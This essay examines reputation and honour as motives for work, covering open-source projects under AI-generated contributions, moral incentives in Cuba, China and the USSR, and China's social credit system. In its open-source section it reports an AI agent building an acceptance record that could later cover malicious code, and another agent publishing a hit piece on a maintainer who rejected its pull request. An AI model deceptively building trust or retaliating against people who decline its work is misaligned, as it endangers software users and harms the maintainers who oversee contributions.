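In the essay *Homesteading the Noosphere* (1998), the programmer Eric Raymond compared open source with the potlatch. He argued that people who have plenty of what they need to survive compete for status by giving things away. Programmers had as much disk space and computing power as they wanted, so they competed mainly for reputation among other programmers. Custom protected that reputation. Removing someone's name from a project's credits was a serious offence, and starting a rival version of a project (a "fork") needed a good excuse.

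Someone who gives away a program still has it, unlike someone who gives away a blanket, and ten million people can use the program as easily as ten. Competing to give software away therefore uses up little besides the programmers' time.

In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole argued that programmers do unpaid work partly because public code shows employers and investors how good they are, which can lead to a better job or funding for a company. They accepted that programmers also enjoy recognition from their peers, but pointed out that both motives draw people to projects where the right audience can see the work and the results reveal talent.

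While programmers still need jobs, it is hard to tell whether they contribute to open source for their peers' respect or to impress employers. If wages stopped mattering, Raymond's theory predicts that open source would flourish, but much of it would stop if most people contribute to get hired.

### What contributors say

Karim Lakhani and Robert Wolf surveyed 684 open-source contributors for *Why Hackers Do What They Do* (2005) and let each choose up to three reasons for taking part. About 45% chose intellectual stimulation and 41% improving their skills. Only 11% chose their reputation among other open-source programmers, and about 18% chose professional status. Roughly 40% were paid for their open-source work.

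For *The Shifting Sands of Motivation*, Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues (2021) asked 242 contributors many of the same questions in 2020. Reputation rose from last to fifth among the ten reasons that both surveys asked about. Of the 2020 respondents, 67% agreed that they contributed partly to improve their careers, while 91% agreed that they found programming fun.

The researchers also asked people to say in their own words why they had started and why they continued. Respondents could give more than one reason.

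| Reason | Why they started | Why they continued |
|---|---|---|
| They needed the software themselves | 29.0% | 21.7% |
| Learning | 20.7% | 22.6% |
| Altruism | 18.0% | 26.7% |
| Belief in open source as a cause | 12.9% | 8.8% |
| Giving back | 12.9% | 18.0% |
| Pay | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Fun | 9.2% | 18.9% |
| Reputation | 4.1% | 10.6% |
| Career | 4.1% | 6.9% |
| Enjoying the group's company | 3.2% | 8.8% |

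Many people seem to start contributing to open source because a program they use is broken, and to stay because they enjoy the work and the company of other contributors. Reputation matters more to those who stay, but only about one in ten mentioned it. Career motives were strongest among beginners. The odds of naming a career as a reason to continue were ten times higher for people with up to three years' experience than for those with at least fifteen. The more experienced group was more likely to mention altruism and pay.

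Nobody in this survey had given up on open source, so the survey can't explain why others left. Almost half the responses came through a link on Twitter, which may have attracted people who like being noticed. On the other hand, respondents may have understated how much they want a reputation, since that is unflattering to admit. A survey would also miss most of what Brennan and Pettit call the virtual pursuit of esteem, because people hardly think about recognition until it stops.

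### What contributors do when the rewards change

In *What Makes Geeks Tick?* (2020), Lei Xu, Tingting Nian and Luís Cabral tested for career motives among users of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions and earn public reputation points when others vote for their answers. After finding a new job, users did 23.7% less of the work that earned points, but only 7.4% less of the work that earned none, such as tidying up other people's posts. A new job leaves less time for both, so the second figure roughly estimates the effect of lost time. The remaining drop of about 16 percentage points was probably in work that people had been doing to impress employers.

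More than three-quarters of the point-earning work continued. But someone who has just found a job may want a better one in a few years, so the drop would probably be larger if answers could never lead to a job.

Recognition on Wikipedia can motivate people even though it has almost no value to employers. Jana Gallus (2017) ran an experiment with about 4,000 newcomers to the German-language site, who edited under pseudonyms. She gave a purely symbolic award to some of them, chosen at random. The award raised the share who were still editing the next month by about 20%, and some of the effect lasted for a year.

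Michael Restivo and Arnout van de Rijt (2012) ran a similar experiment with the most productive 1% of Wikipedia's contributors. They gave some of them a "barnstar", an informal award that any editor can post on another's page. Recipients did 60% more work than a comparison group over the next three months. When the researchers repeated the experiment with less active editors, the award did not increase their work, and recipients were more likely to leave. This is hard to reconcile with Gallus's result. The results may differ because newcomers see an award as a welcome, while occasional editors see it as a sign that they have done enough.

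Public counters can also encourage the wrong kind of effort. Until May 2016, GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code, displayed how many days in a row each person had contributed. Lukas Moldon, Markus Strohmaier and Johannes Wachs (2021) found that after GitHub removed the counters without warning, long streaks became rarer, people worked less at weekends, and days with just one contribution from a person became less common. Some people had evidently been making a token change each day to extend their streaks.

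A wider comparison also suggests that reputation has to be visible to motivate people. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (Omidmand and Nosratabadi, 2026) combined 41 studies of open source and similar projects. On platforms with public points, ranks or badges, people who cared more about reputation contributed more (a correlation of 0.35). On platforms without them, the correlation was 0.00, though this figure comes from only three groups of people. Correlations can't establish what caused the difference. For example, projects with public rankings may attract people who like to compete.

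### How much would survive without careers?

Some of what looks like volunteering is paid work. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey estimating that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as employees' time. Some of those employees would stop contributing if they no longer needed a wage.

But people who didn't need jobs would also have more free time. In the studies that Omidmand and Nosratabadi combined, altruism had a correlation of 0.53 with people's intention to keep contributing but only 0.21 with how much they actually contributed. For money, both figures were 0.25. One explanation the researchers suggest is that employers set aside hours for the work, while volunteers have to find time after working elsewhere. Altruistic people may also exaggerate their plans in surveys. If lack of time is the main obstacle,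 people who didn't need jobs would do more of what they already intend to do.

Dull work is probably the most vulnerable. Writing a clever new feature is interesting and earns credit, but someone also has to review other people's code, reproduce bugs and answer the same questions repeatedly. That work is closer to gathering shellfish on Mer than to hunting turtles. WordPress, an open-source program for building websites, publicly thanks people for testing and helping users as well as for writing code. Such credit is easy to give, but nobody has tested whether it would keep people doing dull work for years if it didn't help them find a job.

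### When effort stopped working as a filter

Until recently, a pull request took effort. The contributor had to understand the code, make a change that worked and explain it. Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, point out that maintainers could infer from this effort that the change was probably worth reading and that, even if it wasn't, the person might be worth teaching.

AI coding tools weakened both signals. In "vibe coding", someone describes in ordinary language what a program should do and an AI agent writes it. The agent can also write the explanation and answer the maintainer's questions. In February 2026, GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* summed up the problem: "The cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not." The title refers to 1993, when internet discussion groups, which had taught their customs to new students each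 September, began to receive newcomers all year.

More contributions can leave an open source project worse off. Suppose a maintainer has ten hours a week for reviews, and each review takes half an hour. If 20 pull requests arrive each week and half are good, she accepts 10. If AI tools raise the number to 200, of which 20 are good, and she can't tell which ones without reviewing them, she still reviews only 20 and finds about 2 good ones. The project then accepts a fifth as much good work as before, even though contributors submit twice as much.

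She may then do better to ignore strangers altogether. Reviewing a stranger's work is worthwhile only if

chance that it is good × benefit if it is good > burden of the review

If a good change saves her four hours, a half-hour review used to save her an expected 0.5 × 4 = 2 hours. It now saves an expected 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 hours, less than the half hour she spends. This leaves out the chance that a stranger will become a long-term contributor, which is also harder to judge when an AI agent may have done all the work.

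The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, reported that about 20% of the security reports the project received in 2025 were worthless and AI-generated. Volunteers spent hours investigating flaws that didn't exist. The project stopped paying rewards for security reports, which removed a financial reason to send worthless ones, but people could still send them in the hope of getting credit for a discovery.

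GitHub responded by letting projects accept pull requests only from approved collaborators or turn them off. It was also considering requirements that contributions would have to meet before anyone could submit them. GitHub acknowledged that restrictions could affect well-meaning newcomers most, so it made them optional.

Robles and German examined the AI rules of 209 projects, of which 42 banned AI contributions. Of the projects with bans, 34 cited the burden on maintainers, 33 cited code quality and 24 cited copyright. Another 34 projects allowed AI under certain conditions, and all of them required contributors to understand what they submitted. Robles and German deliberately included unusual policies, so their sample can't be used to estimate how common bans are. In an earlier study of 1,000 of the most popular projects on GitHub, only 118 had any policy on AI.

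Some projects allow code written with AI but forbid bug reports written by it, because they can test code automatically, while a report of an imaginary bug looks genuine until someone has spent time trying to reproduce it. Other projects, including the terminal program Ghostty, exempt their own maintainers from AI rules that apply to outsiders, so people with a good reputation can now use tools that would get a stranger's work rejected.

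### Vouching and denouncing

Ghostty's creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, went further in February 2026 with a system that replaces the old signal of effort with a personal recommendation (mitchellh, 2026, *Vouch*).

The project keeps a text file with one username per line. A plain name means someone has vouched for that person. A minus sign before the name means someone has denounced them, and the line can include a reason. Anyone not in the file is unknown.

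The software lets through pull requests from people on the vouched list, existing collaborators and approved bots. Depending on the project's settings, it can close requests from everyone else or only from people on the denounced list.

To get in, a newcomer typically introduces herself in a public discussion. A collaborator with enough authority replies "vouch", and the software adds her name to the file. Replying "denounce" works the same way. Each project decides whom to vouch for or denounce, and what the consequences should be. Willison (2026), in *Vouch*, quotes Hashimoto's explanation: "I'm not the value police for the world."

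The most ambitious part of the system lets projects read each other's lists, so someone who has earned trust in one project can start work in another without a new introduction. Someone denounced in one project may also be blocked from others.

Within days, another programmer, rosslazer, took this further in *Show HN*, announcing an index that collects every public Vouch file on GitHub. It scores each person, giving more weight to recommendations from popular projects. The next step would be to let projects use the index to approve contributors automatically.

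A project that admits only contributors whom someone has vouched for stops spammers from returning under new names, but it also shuts out every honest person who knows nobody in the project. If it instead blocks only people who have been denounced, honest strangers can join, but a spammer can return with a new account.

### When an AI agent has the reputation

Records of accepted work are also becoming easier to manufacture. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) reports that projects accepted 6,819 (72%) of 9,427 pull requests that AI agents had produced by August 2025. The people using these agents had all contributed to open source before 2025, so newcomers would probably have had less success.

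The security company Socket reported in February 2026 that an AI agent using the name Kai Gritun had opened more than 100 pull requests in about two weeks, and that several projects had accepted its code. Socket worried that someone could use a record built this way to slip in malicious code later. Jia Tan needed over two years to earn one project's trust. An agent could try the same in hundreds of projects at once, though maintainers may learn to give less weight to a long list of small fixes.

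Agents can damage reputations too. In the same month, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting library Matplotlib, turned down a pull request from an AI agent. Shambaugh's account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes how the agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. People hold back from open shaming because it takes effort and risks a quarrel, but neither deters an agent.

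### Has AI let more people take part?

AI can help people who struggle with written English or an unfamiliar programming language. Someone who could never have fixed a bug alone may now be able to fix it and understand the fix.

The evidence that AI coding tools have widened participation is mixed. *From Conversation to Contribution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined projects whose developers had publicly stored their conversations with these tools. In 608 of these projects, the average number of active contributors rose from 1.4 before the first recorded conversation to 1.7 afterwards, but the typical project still had only one. Most were new, and new projects tend to gain contributors anyway. A group of 114 larger and older projects did not show the same broadening.

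In a survey by the same researchers, 80% of respondents said that AI support made them more comfortable making a first contribution. Only 25 people responded, all from projects that already used AI. They also worried more about maintaining other people's AI-generated code than their own, and maintainers may feel the same way about code from these contributors.

Fang and colleagues also cite Song, Agarwal and Wen, who found that GitHub's AI assistant increased participation and output in open-source projects but lengthened the time needed to integrate the work. More people can now contribute, but the number who can review contributions has not grown as fast.

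Some projects try to protect beginners from this competition. LLVM, a set of tools for building programming languages, forbids using AI on tasks labelled "good first issue". These tasks are rarely urgent, and the project keeps them so that newcomers can learn. An AI agent could finish them quickly, but the project would then lose a way to train future maintainers.

### Whose work is the agent using?

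AI may also reduce the esteem that maintainers get from users. A programmer who chose a package herself would read its documentation, see who wrote it and perhaps thank them. If an AI agent chooses the package for her, she may never learn its name or who wrote it.

Koren and colleagues turned this into a model. If v is the share of users who reach a project through an AI agent, and only direct users reward its author, then

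reward per user = old reward × (1 − v)

The reward includes reputation, job offers and money. In the model, the number of projects that people share is proportional to

reward per user ÷ burden of sharing

The burden of sharing covers documentation and maintenance. If 70% of users rely on agents, the reward and the number of shared projects both fall by 70%. AI also cuts the cost of developing software, but only by about 12% with the paper's preferred values. The formulas imply that users are about 36% worse off despite having better tools. To keep as many developers starting projects as before, the reward could fall by no more than 11%.

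These figures depend heavily on the assumption that people still do most of the work. If AI reduced the labour needed for a project by about 84%, the same formulas imply that as many people as before would start one. But the number of shared projects would still be down by 70% unless AI also cut the burden of sharing by 70%. That may well happen, since agents can write documentation and fix bugs.

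Authors are already losing contact with users. Koren and colleagues cite research showing that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites where few people had access to ChatGPT. Adam Wathan, who created the web design tool Tailwind CSS, reported in 2026 that the tool was more popular than ever, but that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by nearly 80%.

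The researchers suggest that AI companies share subscription income with the authors whose packages their agents use, much as music services pay musicians. These payments would help less if money no longer motivated people. But the records needed to divide the money could also let agents name the people whose work they had used, which would restore some of the lost credit.

### The five questions

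| Question | A single open-source project | Wikipedia | Shared denunciation lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is at stake? | Standing, influence and sometimes a career | Standing and the right to edit | Access to many projects, and sometimes a career |
| Can people leave? | Yes, and they can take a copy of the code | Yes | They can leave a project but stay on the list |
| Can they go unobserved? | Partly, under a pseudonym | Partly, under a pseudonym | Only by starting again as an unknown |
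| Can they contest the verdict? | Informally, with the maintainers | Yes, another administrator can review a block | Only project by project, if at all |
| Are there other sources of esteem? | Yes, including other projects | Yes | Fewer as more projects share lists |

Ordinary open source does well on these tests, mainly because people can fork a project. A programmer who falls out with the maintainers can copy all the code and start a rival version, whereas a member leaving a kibbutz couldn't duplicate its orchard. The programmer would still have to attract users and other contributors, who mostly stay with the original.

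Shared lists make a mistake much more serious. Suppose an honest contributor works with 50 projects, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly denouncing her. If they keep separate lists, she can expect to lose access to half a project on average. If each project blocks anyone denounced by another, her chance of losing access to all 50 is

1 − 0.99^50 = 39%

A project might denounce someone for sending worthless code or because of a political quarrel, and other projects may copy the denunciation without checking the reason. Vouch lets a project remove a name, but Git keeps the old version of the file, so an employer could still find the denunciation years later, even if the person had made amends.

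If a single score gives the most weight to recommendations from popular projects, a few maintainers will have great influence over who can work elsewhere. Early luck in impressing them could also compound, as in Pólya's urn.

Newcomers have the least protection because nobody has accused them of anything, so they have no verdict to contest. They need a stranger to notice them, and the people who could vouch for them are the same overworked maintainers the system is meant to protect. Projects could reduce the harm by sharing recommendations but not denunciations, letting old denunciations expire, and reserving some review time for unknown people. Reserving review time would let in some worthless AI-generated work, but would give honest beginners with no contacts a way to earn a first recommendation.

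## Honours in place of wages in the Soviet Union, Cuba and Mao's China

Open-source volunteers can work for credit because they have other means of support. In the twentieth century, communist governments tried to use honour to motivate people who cut cane, mined coal and grew rice for a living, most of whom had never volunteered. Economists call honour, praise or blame a moral incentive when an authority uses it in place of pay.

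### Guevara's case against bonuses

The best-known argument for moral incentives comes from Che Guevara, the Argentine revolutionary who ran Cuba's industry ministry in the early 1960s. In *Socialism and man in Cuba*, Guevara (1965) warned that leaders of a poor country would be tempted to speed up growth with bonuses and profits. These might work, but they would also teach people to work for personal gain. The country could then industrialise without developing the socialist outlook it had wanted to build. This is a claim about crowding out, but it concerns how pay changes people's values over many years, whereas Bénabou and Tirole's model concerns what observers infer from a payment.

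Guevara had seen Cubans make great sacrifices during the missile crisis of 1962 and after a hurricane the following year. The difficulty was getting the same effort on ordinary days. He wanted to turn society into "a gigantic school", where the state taught new values and people who had absorbed them influenced those who hadn't. He still allowed some material rewards, preferably ones a group shared.

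Guevara openly acknowledged that this involved pressure. He thought a vanguard would make sacrifices out of conviction, but everyone else still needed "incentives and pressures of a certain intensity". Even voluntary work had a coercive side, which Fidel Castro, Cuba's leader, called "moral compulsion". Guevara expected this compulsion to fade as working for others became a habit.

Zimbalist, in *Incentives and Planning in Cuba*, describes the other side of the debate. Carlos Rafael Rodríguez argued that many workers were not yet ready to give according to their ability and take according to their need, so they still required bonuses. He also thought enterprises would waste resources if the state covered their losses.

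### What Cuba changed

Guevara's side won after he had left the government. In 1966 Cuba ended piece rates and bonuses, under which a worker who beat the quota by 10% had earned 5% more. The state took every enterprise's profits and covered its losses. People still earned unequal wages, but working harder no longer raised them.

The government offered titles and public praise instead. Castro (1970) began *Discurso del Comandante Fidel Castro el 26 de julio de 1970* by greeting cane cutters who were "heroes of labour", exemplary workers chosen to attend, and the "millionaire" brigades, which had each cut a million arrobas of cane (about 11,500 tonnes). Students, soldiers and factory workers left their usual jobs to join the harvest. Roberto Bernardo's *The Theory of Moral Incentives in Cuba* (1971) treats such appeals as a replacement for the labour market, because they had to draw people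 to the right jobs as well as make them work hard.

Wages had also stopped mattering much because people had money but little to spend it on. The state rationed most consumer goods, and Castro said in the same speech that Cubans held 3 billion pesos in cash and savings. For a population of about 8.3 million, that was roughly 360 pesos each, or nearly six months' pay for the lowest-paid farm worker in 1965.

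Cuba is therefore a rare case of a whole economy in which pay had become a much weaker incentive to work. This happened because goods were scarce, whereas machines might have the same effect by making goods plentiful.

### Absence, sugar and the law against loafing

According to Zimbalist, a minority of workers responded to the appeals for sacrifice, but absenteeism rose overall. He cites an estimate that the labour cost per unit of output rose by 12.7% between 1966 and 1970.

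Workers who did turn up often spent part of the day idle. New Zealand Press Association's *Cuban Workers Apathetic*, a news report from October 1969, cites a survey of 187 factories in which employees spent 5 hours and 44 minutes of an eight-hour day (72%) on production. The figure came from Cuba's official newspaper. Its editors had no wish to embarrass the revolution, but the government was campaigning against idleness at the time, so bad figures were useful to it. Workers may also have lost some of the time waiting for parts. A Communist Party official added that young workers were producing less than older ones, which fits poorly with Guevara's theory, since the young had spent the most time in the "gigantic school".

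The largest test was Cuba's 1970 sugar harvest. Castro set a target of ten million tons and staked the "honor and dignity of the Cuban Revolution" on meeting it, according to the introduction to his speech in The New York Review of Books. Cuba produced a record 8.5 million tons, 15% short of the target.

The effort also hurt the rest of the economy. Castro told the crowd that milk production had fallen by 25% in the first five months of the year compared with 1969, and deliveries of steel bars by 38%. Factories making clothes, toothpaste and crackers had lost workers to the fields.

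He also said that 75,000 people who were not housewives, students or disabled did not work. In 1971 Cuba made work compulsory. Absentee workers could lose their holidays and some social benefits, and the worst offenders could be sent to labour camps. *The Elasticity of Truth* (2020), a chapter by the historian Rachel Hynson, describes an earlier law, from 1961, that let the Interior Ministry sentence people it considered dangerous without due process. Officials used farm labour to reform men they thought idle, mostly without success. The government always combined honours with coercion, even in the years when it praised honours most.

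### How Chinese villagers rated one another

Cuban officials gave out most of the honours, but in many Chinese villages neighbours judged one another, and their judgments determined part of each family's income. The method came from Dazhai, a village in the northern province of Shanxi that Mao Zedong promoted as a model for the whole countryside from 1964. Villagers farmed in production teams, usually of a few dozen households, and earned work points that entitled them to a share of the team's income.

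Under the Dazhai system, a team first chose a pacesetter, someone who worked hard and had the right political attitude, and gave that person a high rating, such as 10 points a day. For everyone else, the team's record keeper noted only which days they worked. At a meeting, each member then stood up and proposed a rating for himself or herself compared with the pacesetter. The others discussed the proposal and raised or lowered it, taking account of skill, strength, effort and devotion to the collective. At the end of the year, each member received

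income = rating × days worked × (team's shared income ÷ team's total points)

Suppose a team has 50 workers who each work 300 days, with an average rating of 8. That makes 120,000 points. If the team has 12,000 yuan to share, each point is worth 0.1 yuan, and Li, who has a rating of 9, receives 270 yuan. If the meeting lowers his rating to 8.5, he loses about 15 yuan, and each of the other 49 gains about 0.3 yuan. The others have almost no financial reason to argue for an accurate rating, and they have to keep working beside him.

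Unger's *Collective incentives in the Chinese countryside* (1978) drew lessons from a village in southern China that he called Chen Village. *Chen Village* (1984), by Anita Chan, Richard Madsen and Unger, told its story at greater length, using interviews with people who had moved to Hong Kong. Villagers worked harder under the rating system at first. But a low rating publicly took away both money and respect, so people fought over small differences and old grudges came out in the meetings. To keep the peace, teams met less often and gave people similar ratings.

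The narrow range of ratings weakened the incentive. If ratings run from 6 to 10, the best worker earns two-thirds more per day than the worst. If they run from 8 to 9, the difference is only 12.5%. Strong workers in Chen Village resented earning hardly more than slower neighbours and put in less effort, and the village eventually went back to paying by the task. Emigrants may remember the meetings more harshly than those who stayed, but online buyers also avoid giving ratings that hurt the seller, even though most never have to meet them.

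### Why Stakhanov is a poor test

The Soviet Union gave workers honours on a huge scale but never relied on honour alone. In 1929 it revived the title "shock worker" for people who exceeded their quota. Siegelbaum, in *Shock Workers*, attributes the revival partly to the lack of other incentives to work hard. In August 1935, the miner Alexei Stakhanov cut 102 tonnes of coal in one shift, about 14 times his quota, while other men propped up the roof behind him. The government made him famous and urged everyone to set records.

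Stakhanovites, as his imitators became known, received material rewards as well as fame. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Year of the Stakhanovite* describes newsreels that showed them driving cars they had received as gifts and moving into comfortable flats. Time's *Russia* quotes a speech in which Stalin rejected the idea that "material leveling" could strengthen socialism. Nobody can tell how many of these workers were motivated by honour rather than material rewards. Their production records also gave managers grounds to raise everyone's quotas, so a miner honoured by the state could lose the goodwill of his fellow miners.

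### Why moral incentives failed in Cuba

The economist Mesa-Lago (1991) calls the years from 1966 to 1970 in Cuba a failed application of Guevara's model. However, much of that failure had little to do with people's motives.

By Castro's account, Cubans cut enough cane for almost ten million tons of sugar, but the mills couldn't process it properly. A cement factory in Santiago lost 50,000 tons of production because its silos were full and it lacked the trucks to empty them, while people in the same city had no cement to repair their homes. Better-motivated workers would not have solved the lack of trucks.

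Shortages in Cuba also did harm of their own. Bonuses would have achieved little while shop shelves were empty, so Cuba's experience can't show that pay would have worked better at the time. The economist Wassily Leontief, writing in The New York Review of Books in January 1971, thought that the threat of hunger and the promise of higher pay worked "incomparably better" than moral incentives. But he allowed that people might change over several generations, especially if the economy could meet their needs comfortably and work became less arduous. Capable machines might create those conditions, though Leontief had no evidence about how people would behave in them.

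Compulsion probably weakened the honours too. Joining a harvest brigade is evidence that people care if they can refuse, but when refusing gets them into trouble, everyone joins and observers learn little about anyone. From October 1969, Cuban workers also needed an official transfer of their employment record before a new workplace could pay them, the New Zealand Press Association reported. Someone whose workmates despised him could therefore find it nearly impossible to start again elsewhere. Many people still stayed away from work, even though the prospect of lasting disgrace should have made them work harder.

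Some of the failure does seem to come from the incentive itself. Leontief pointed out that fellow workers can judge the quantity of someone's work more easily than its quality. Cuban factories made shoes whose soles could fall off after five or ten days in the cane fields. Kibbutzim also had difficulty with quality, but unlike Cuba they kept people coming to work. One likely reason is that a kibbutz member who missed work made all the neighbours slightly poorer. In Cuba the state covered a factory's losses, so a worker's absence had almost no effect on colleagues' incomes. Castro insisted that workers scorned the lazy, and said that most habitual absentees had only recently joined their factories. If so, the absentees had the least standing among their colleagues to lose.

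Cuba's recovery is hard to interpret. Zimbalist cites Mesa-Lago's figure that output per worker rose 21% in 1972, but Cuba didn't link pay to quotas again until 1974. Zimbalist partly credits new union elections and a greater say for workers in running their factories, which may have led them to adopt the factory's goals as their own. The compulsory work law could have helped by reducing absence, or hurt by bringing in thousands of reluctant and poorly trained people. Part of the rise may also have been a return to normal after the harvest pulled so many people away from their jobs.

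The Chinese evidence is just as hard to interpret. From the end of 1978, China let families farm their own plots and keep what they grew beyond a quota, and harvests rose quickly. The economist Justin Yifu Lin (1992) attributed about half of the growth in crop output up to 1984 to this change. But the state also began to pay farmers more for their grain. Hsing, in *Collectivism and Productivity in Rural Development*, finds too little evidence to conclude that collective farming in itself weakened the incentive to work.

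### Equal incomes with unequal wages

Planners in Cuba stopped using wages and prices as guides to what people needed, and honours could not replace that information. Leontief visited a dairy farm whose manager had air-conditioned the cowsheds because cool cows give more milk. The same electricity might have produced more milk if a factory had used it to make fertiliser for cattle feed, but the farm kept no cost accounts, so nobody could tell. A medal would have rewarded the manager's effort without showing whether the electricity had a better use.

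*Equality, Moral Incentives, and the Market* (Carens, 1981) proposes a way to keep the information that market wages provide while giving everyone the same income after tax. Firms would compete and pay whatever wages they need to attract workers. The state would then tax and redistribute earnings so that everyone has the same amount to spend. People would still try to earn as much as they can before tax because they regard it as a duty to society, and they would gain satisfaction and esteem from doing it well.

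Suppose that everyone ends up with 40,000 a year. Maya, an electrician, earns 50,000 before tax in the capital and could earn 65,000 in a mining town that is short of electricians. Her spending money stays the same, so she moves only if

extra earnings before tax × value to her of earning each unit > burden of moving

If each extra 1,000 brings her 1 unit of satisfaction and esteem, she gains 15 units, which outweighs the 12-unit burden of moving, so she goes. No official has to discover that the town lacks electricians or invent a title for people willing to live there. Equal incomes might make prices a better guide to need than they are now, because patients who are now poor could offer as much for a nurse as those who are now rich.

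Much of the later debate among philosophers was about a similar proposal. In *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008), G. A. Cohen argued that people who really believed in equality would take the jobs where they were most useful without demanding extra pay. A common objection is that this would pressure a gifted surgeon to practise surgery when she would rather be a gardener. Cohen replied that people who act on their own convictions are not being forced. That answers the objection for a surgeon who shares the conviction, but one who doesn't would be pushed only by her neighbours' opinion, and whether she is free would depend on what they can do to her.

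Andrew Williams (1998) objected that people can't check whether others are living up to such an ideal, because they can see what someone earns but not what that person could have earned. An untalented man who works as hard as he can may earn 30,000, and so may a brilliant woman who works two days a week. If esteem follows earnings, the two get equal esteem, and someone who earns more through luck or talent gets more than either.

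Like the market, the proposal also fails to reward some useful work. Someone who nurses a parent at home earns nothing before tax, and no single buyer will pay for a safer water supply that everyone shares. A town could post a wage for water inspectors and raise it until enough people applied, even though none of them would keep the money. It would still have to decide how much the inspection was worth. No country has tried Carens's scheme, so the failures in Cuba and China are not direct evidence against it.

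### The five questions

| Question | Cuba, 1966–71 | A Chinese team under the Dazhai system | Carens's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is at stake? | Standing and, for some, benefits and liberty | Part of the family's income, standing and political safety | Standing |
| Can people leave? | With great difficulty | Hardly, since the state tied villagers to their village | Yes, they can change jobs |
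| Can they go unobserved? | Hardly at work | Hardly | Yes, if earnings are private, but this weakens the incentive |
| Can they contest the verdict? | Rarely, since unions did what the state wanted | Only before the neighbours who gave it | They can correct the record but not the market wage |
| Are there other sources of esteem? | Few that the state approved of | Few outside the family | Yes, unless earnings become the main measure |

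The Dazhai meetings were the most coercive use of neighbours' opinions in these cases, because they turned those opinions directly into income and the people who set a rating also heard appeals against it. Teams commonly rated women lower than men, even for similar work, and a woman who objected had to persuade a meeting that took the difference for granted.

Carens's proposal protects everyone's livelihood, but it depends on other people knowing what a person earns. Norway gives some idea of the effect. Tax records there had long been public, and in 2001 newspapers made them easy to search online. Ricardo Perez-Truglia (2020) found that this widened the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians by 29%. Norwegians keep most of what they earn, so the poor could envy their neighbours' spending power as well as their reputation. Under Carens's scheme, low earners would have as much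 to spend as anyone else, but people would be more likely than in Norway to see their low earnings as a failure to do their share.

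## China's social credit system

Chinese courts and government agencies publish official judgments about who is trustworthy, and some of those judgments bar people from buying plane tickets. Norwegian newspapers let people look up what their neighbours earned, but left readers to judge them for themselves.

"Social credit" is a loose name for several kinds of record. Courts publish a list of people who defy their judgments. The tax authority and other agencies keep blacklists of serious offenders in their own fields. Regulators record whether companies obey the rules, and some towns have given residents points for good conduct.

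China has no national score for each citizen, although many foreign reports have described one. Jeremy Daum, an American lawyer who runs the website China Law Translate, has spent years correcting such reports by tracing them back to the Chinese rules. Vincent Brussee, then at the German think tank MERICS, wrote in 2022 that "such a score simply does not exist". Part of the confusion came from Sesame Credit, a private scoring and loyalty programme run by an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. In a 2023 book, Brussee estimated that about 1% of companies and 0.3% of individuals receive a social credit penalty each year. The figure for individuals amounts to about four million people in a population of 1.4 billion.

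Most of these records enforce duties that people already had, such as repaying debts and paying taxes. Only the local point schemes also tried to get people to volunteer.

### From the 2014 outline to the rules of 2026

In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an outline for building the system by 2020. The outline includes the Communist Party's call to "commend sincerity and punish insincerity", as translated on China Copyright and Media, a website edited by the scholar Rogier Creemers. It covered business, government, the courts and society at large, and left local governments to experiment.

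Some local governments went further than the central government wanted. In 2019 officials in Beijing said that cities could reward people for high personal scores but not punish them for low ones. In December 2020 the State Council told agencies to follow the law strictly when they record, list or punish anyone, and to define precisely what counts as credit information, as China Justice Observer explains. A national catalogue issued the next year barred agencies from recording people's religion or their petitions to the government.

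A draft national law followed in November 2022. Brussee complained that it mostly copied existing documents, and NPC Observer, a site that tracks Chinese legislation, still listed it as not enacted in January 2026 (*Social Credit System Development Law*). The system has therefore grown through guidelines and local rules. In March 2025, China's State Council and the Party leadership issued 23 measures meant to bring every type of person and organisation under unified rules. Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) pointed out that these measures still created no universal score and focused on creditworthiness in business.

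The government added three sets of rules in 2026, summarised in *以更有效的激励机制促进诚实守信* (2026), an editorial from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经). In March it published a national list of permitted penalties, partly to stop local officials from inventing their own. Rules on "credit repair", which let people and companies restore their standing, took effect in April. In the autumn it published a national list of over 200 rewards for 25 groups of trustworthy people and organisations.

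### How the courts' list works

Suppose a court orders a shopkeeper, Wen, to repay 200,000 yuan, and he doesn't. His creditor asks the court to enforce the judgment, and the court sends Wen a notice that also warns him he could be put on the list of judgment defaulters. Under rules that the Supreme People's Court revised in 2017, the court can list him if he can pay but refuses, hides his assets, lies about them or resists enforcement. It can't list a child, or someone whose seized property already covers the debt. If the court lists Wen, it must send him a written decision with its reasons.

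The court then publishes the debtor's name and part of his identity card number online. According to Cao (2026), in *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings*, he can't buy plane tickets, high-speed rail tickets or luxury goods. The restrictions can also keep his children out of expensive private schools. Cao writes that the court deliberately uses public exposure to make people comply. In 2019 a court in Hebei province released an app that showed users the listed debtors within 500 metres.

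Wen can get off the list by paying what he owes, or by reaching a settlement and carrying it out. His creditor can also ask the court to remove him. A listing lasts two years for most kinds of evasion, but the court can add one to three years if he used violence or evaded in several ways. If he thinks the listing is wrong, he can file an objection with the court that listed him, which has 15 days to decide, and then ask the next higher court to review the decision. The restrictions stay in force during that review.

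A court can also restrict someone's spending without listing them. Courts in Fujian province have made 94,000 listings since the start of 2025 but imposed 424,700 spending restrictions, according to the Fujian Daily (福建日报) report *《福建省社会信用条例》将于9月16日起施行* (2026). Many debtors are therefore barred from flying even though no court has labelled them dishonest.

In 2017, Human Rights Watch reported that a lawyer, Li Xiaolin, discovered he was on the list when he tried to buy a plane ticket home from a work trip. A court had ordered him to apologise in a defamation case and then judged his apology insincere. A court cannot check sincerity the way it can check whether Wen has paid 200,000 yuan.

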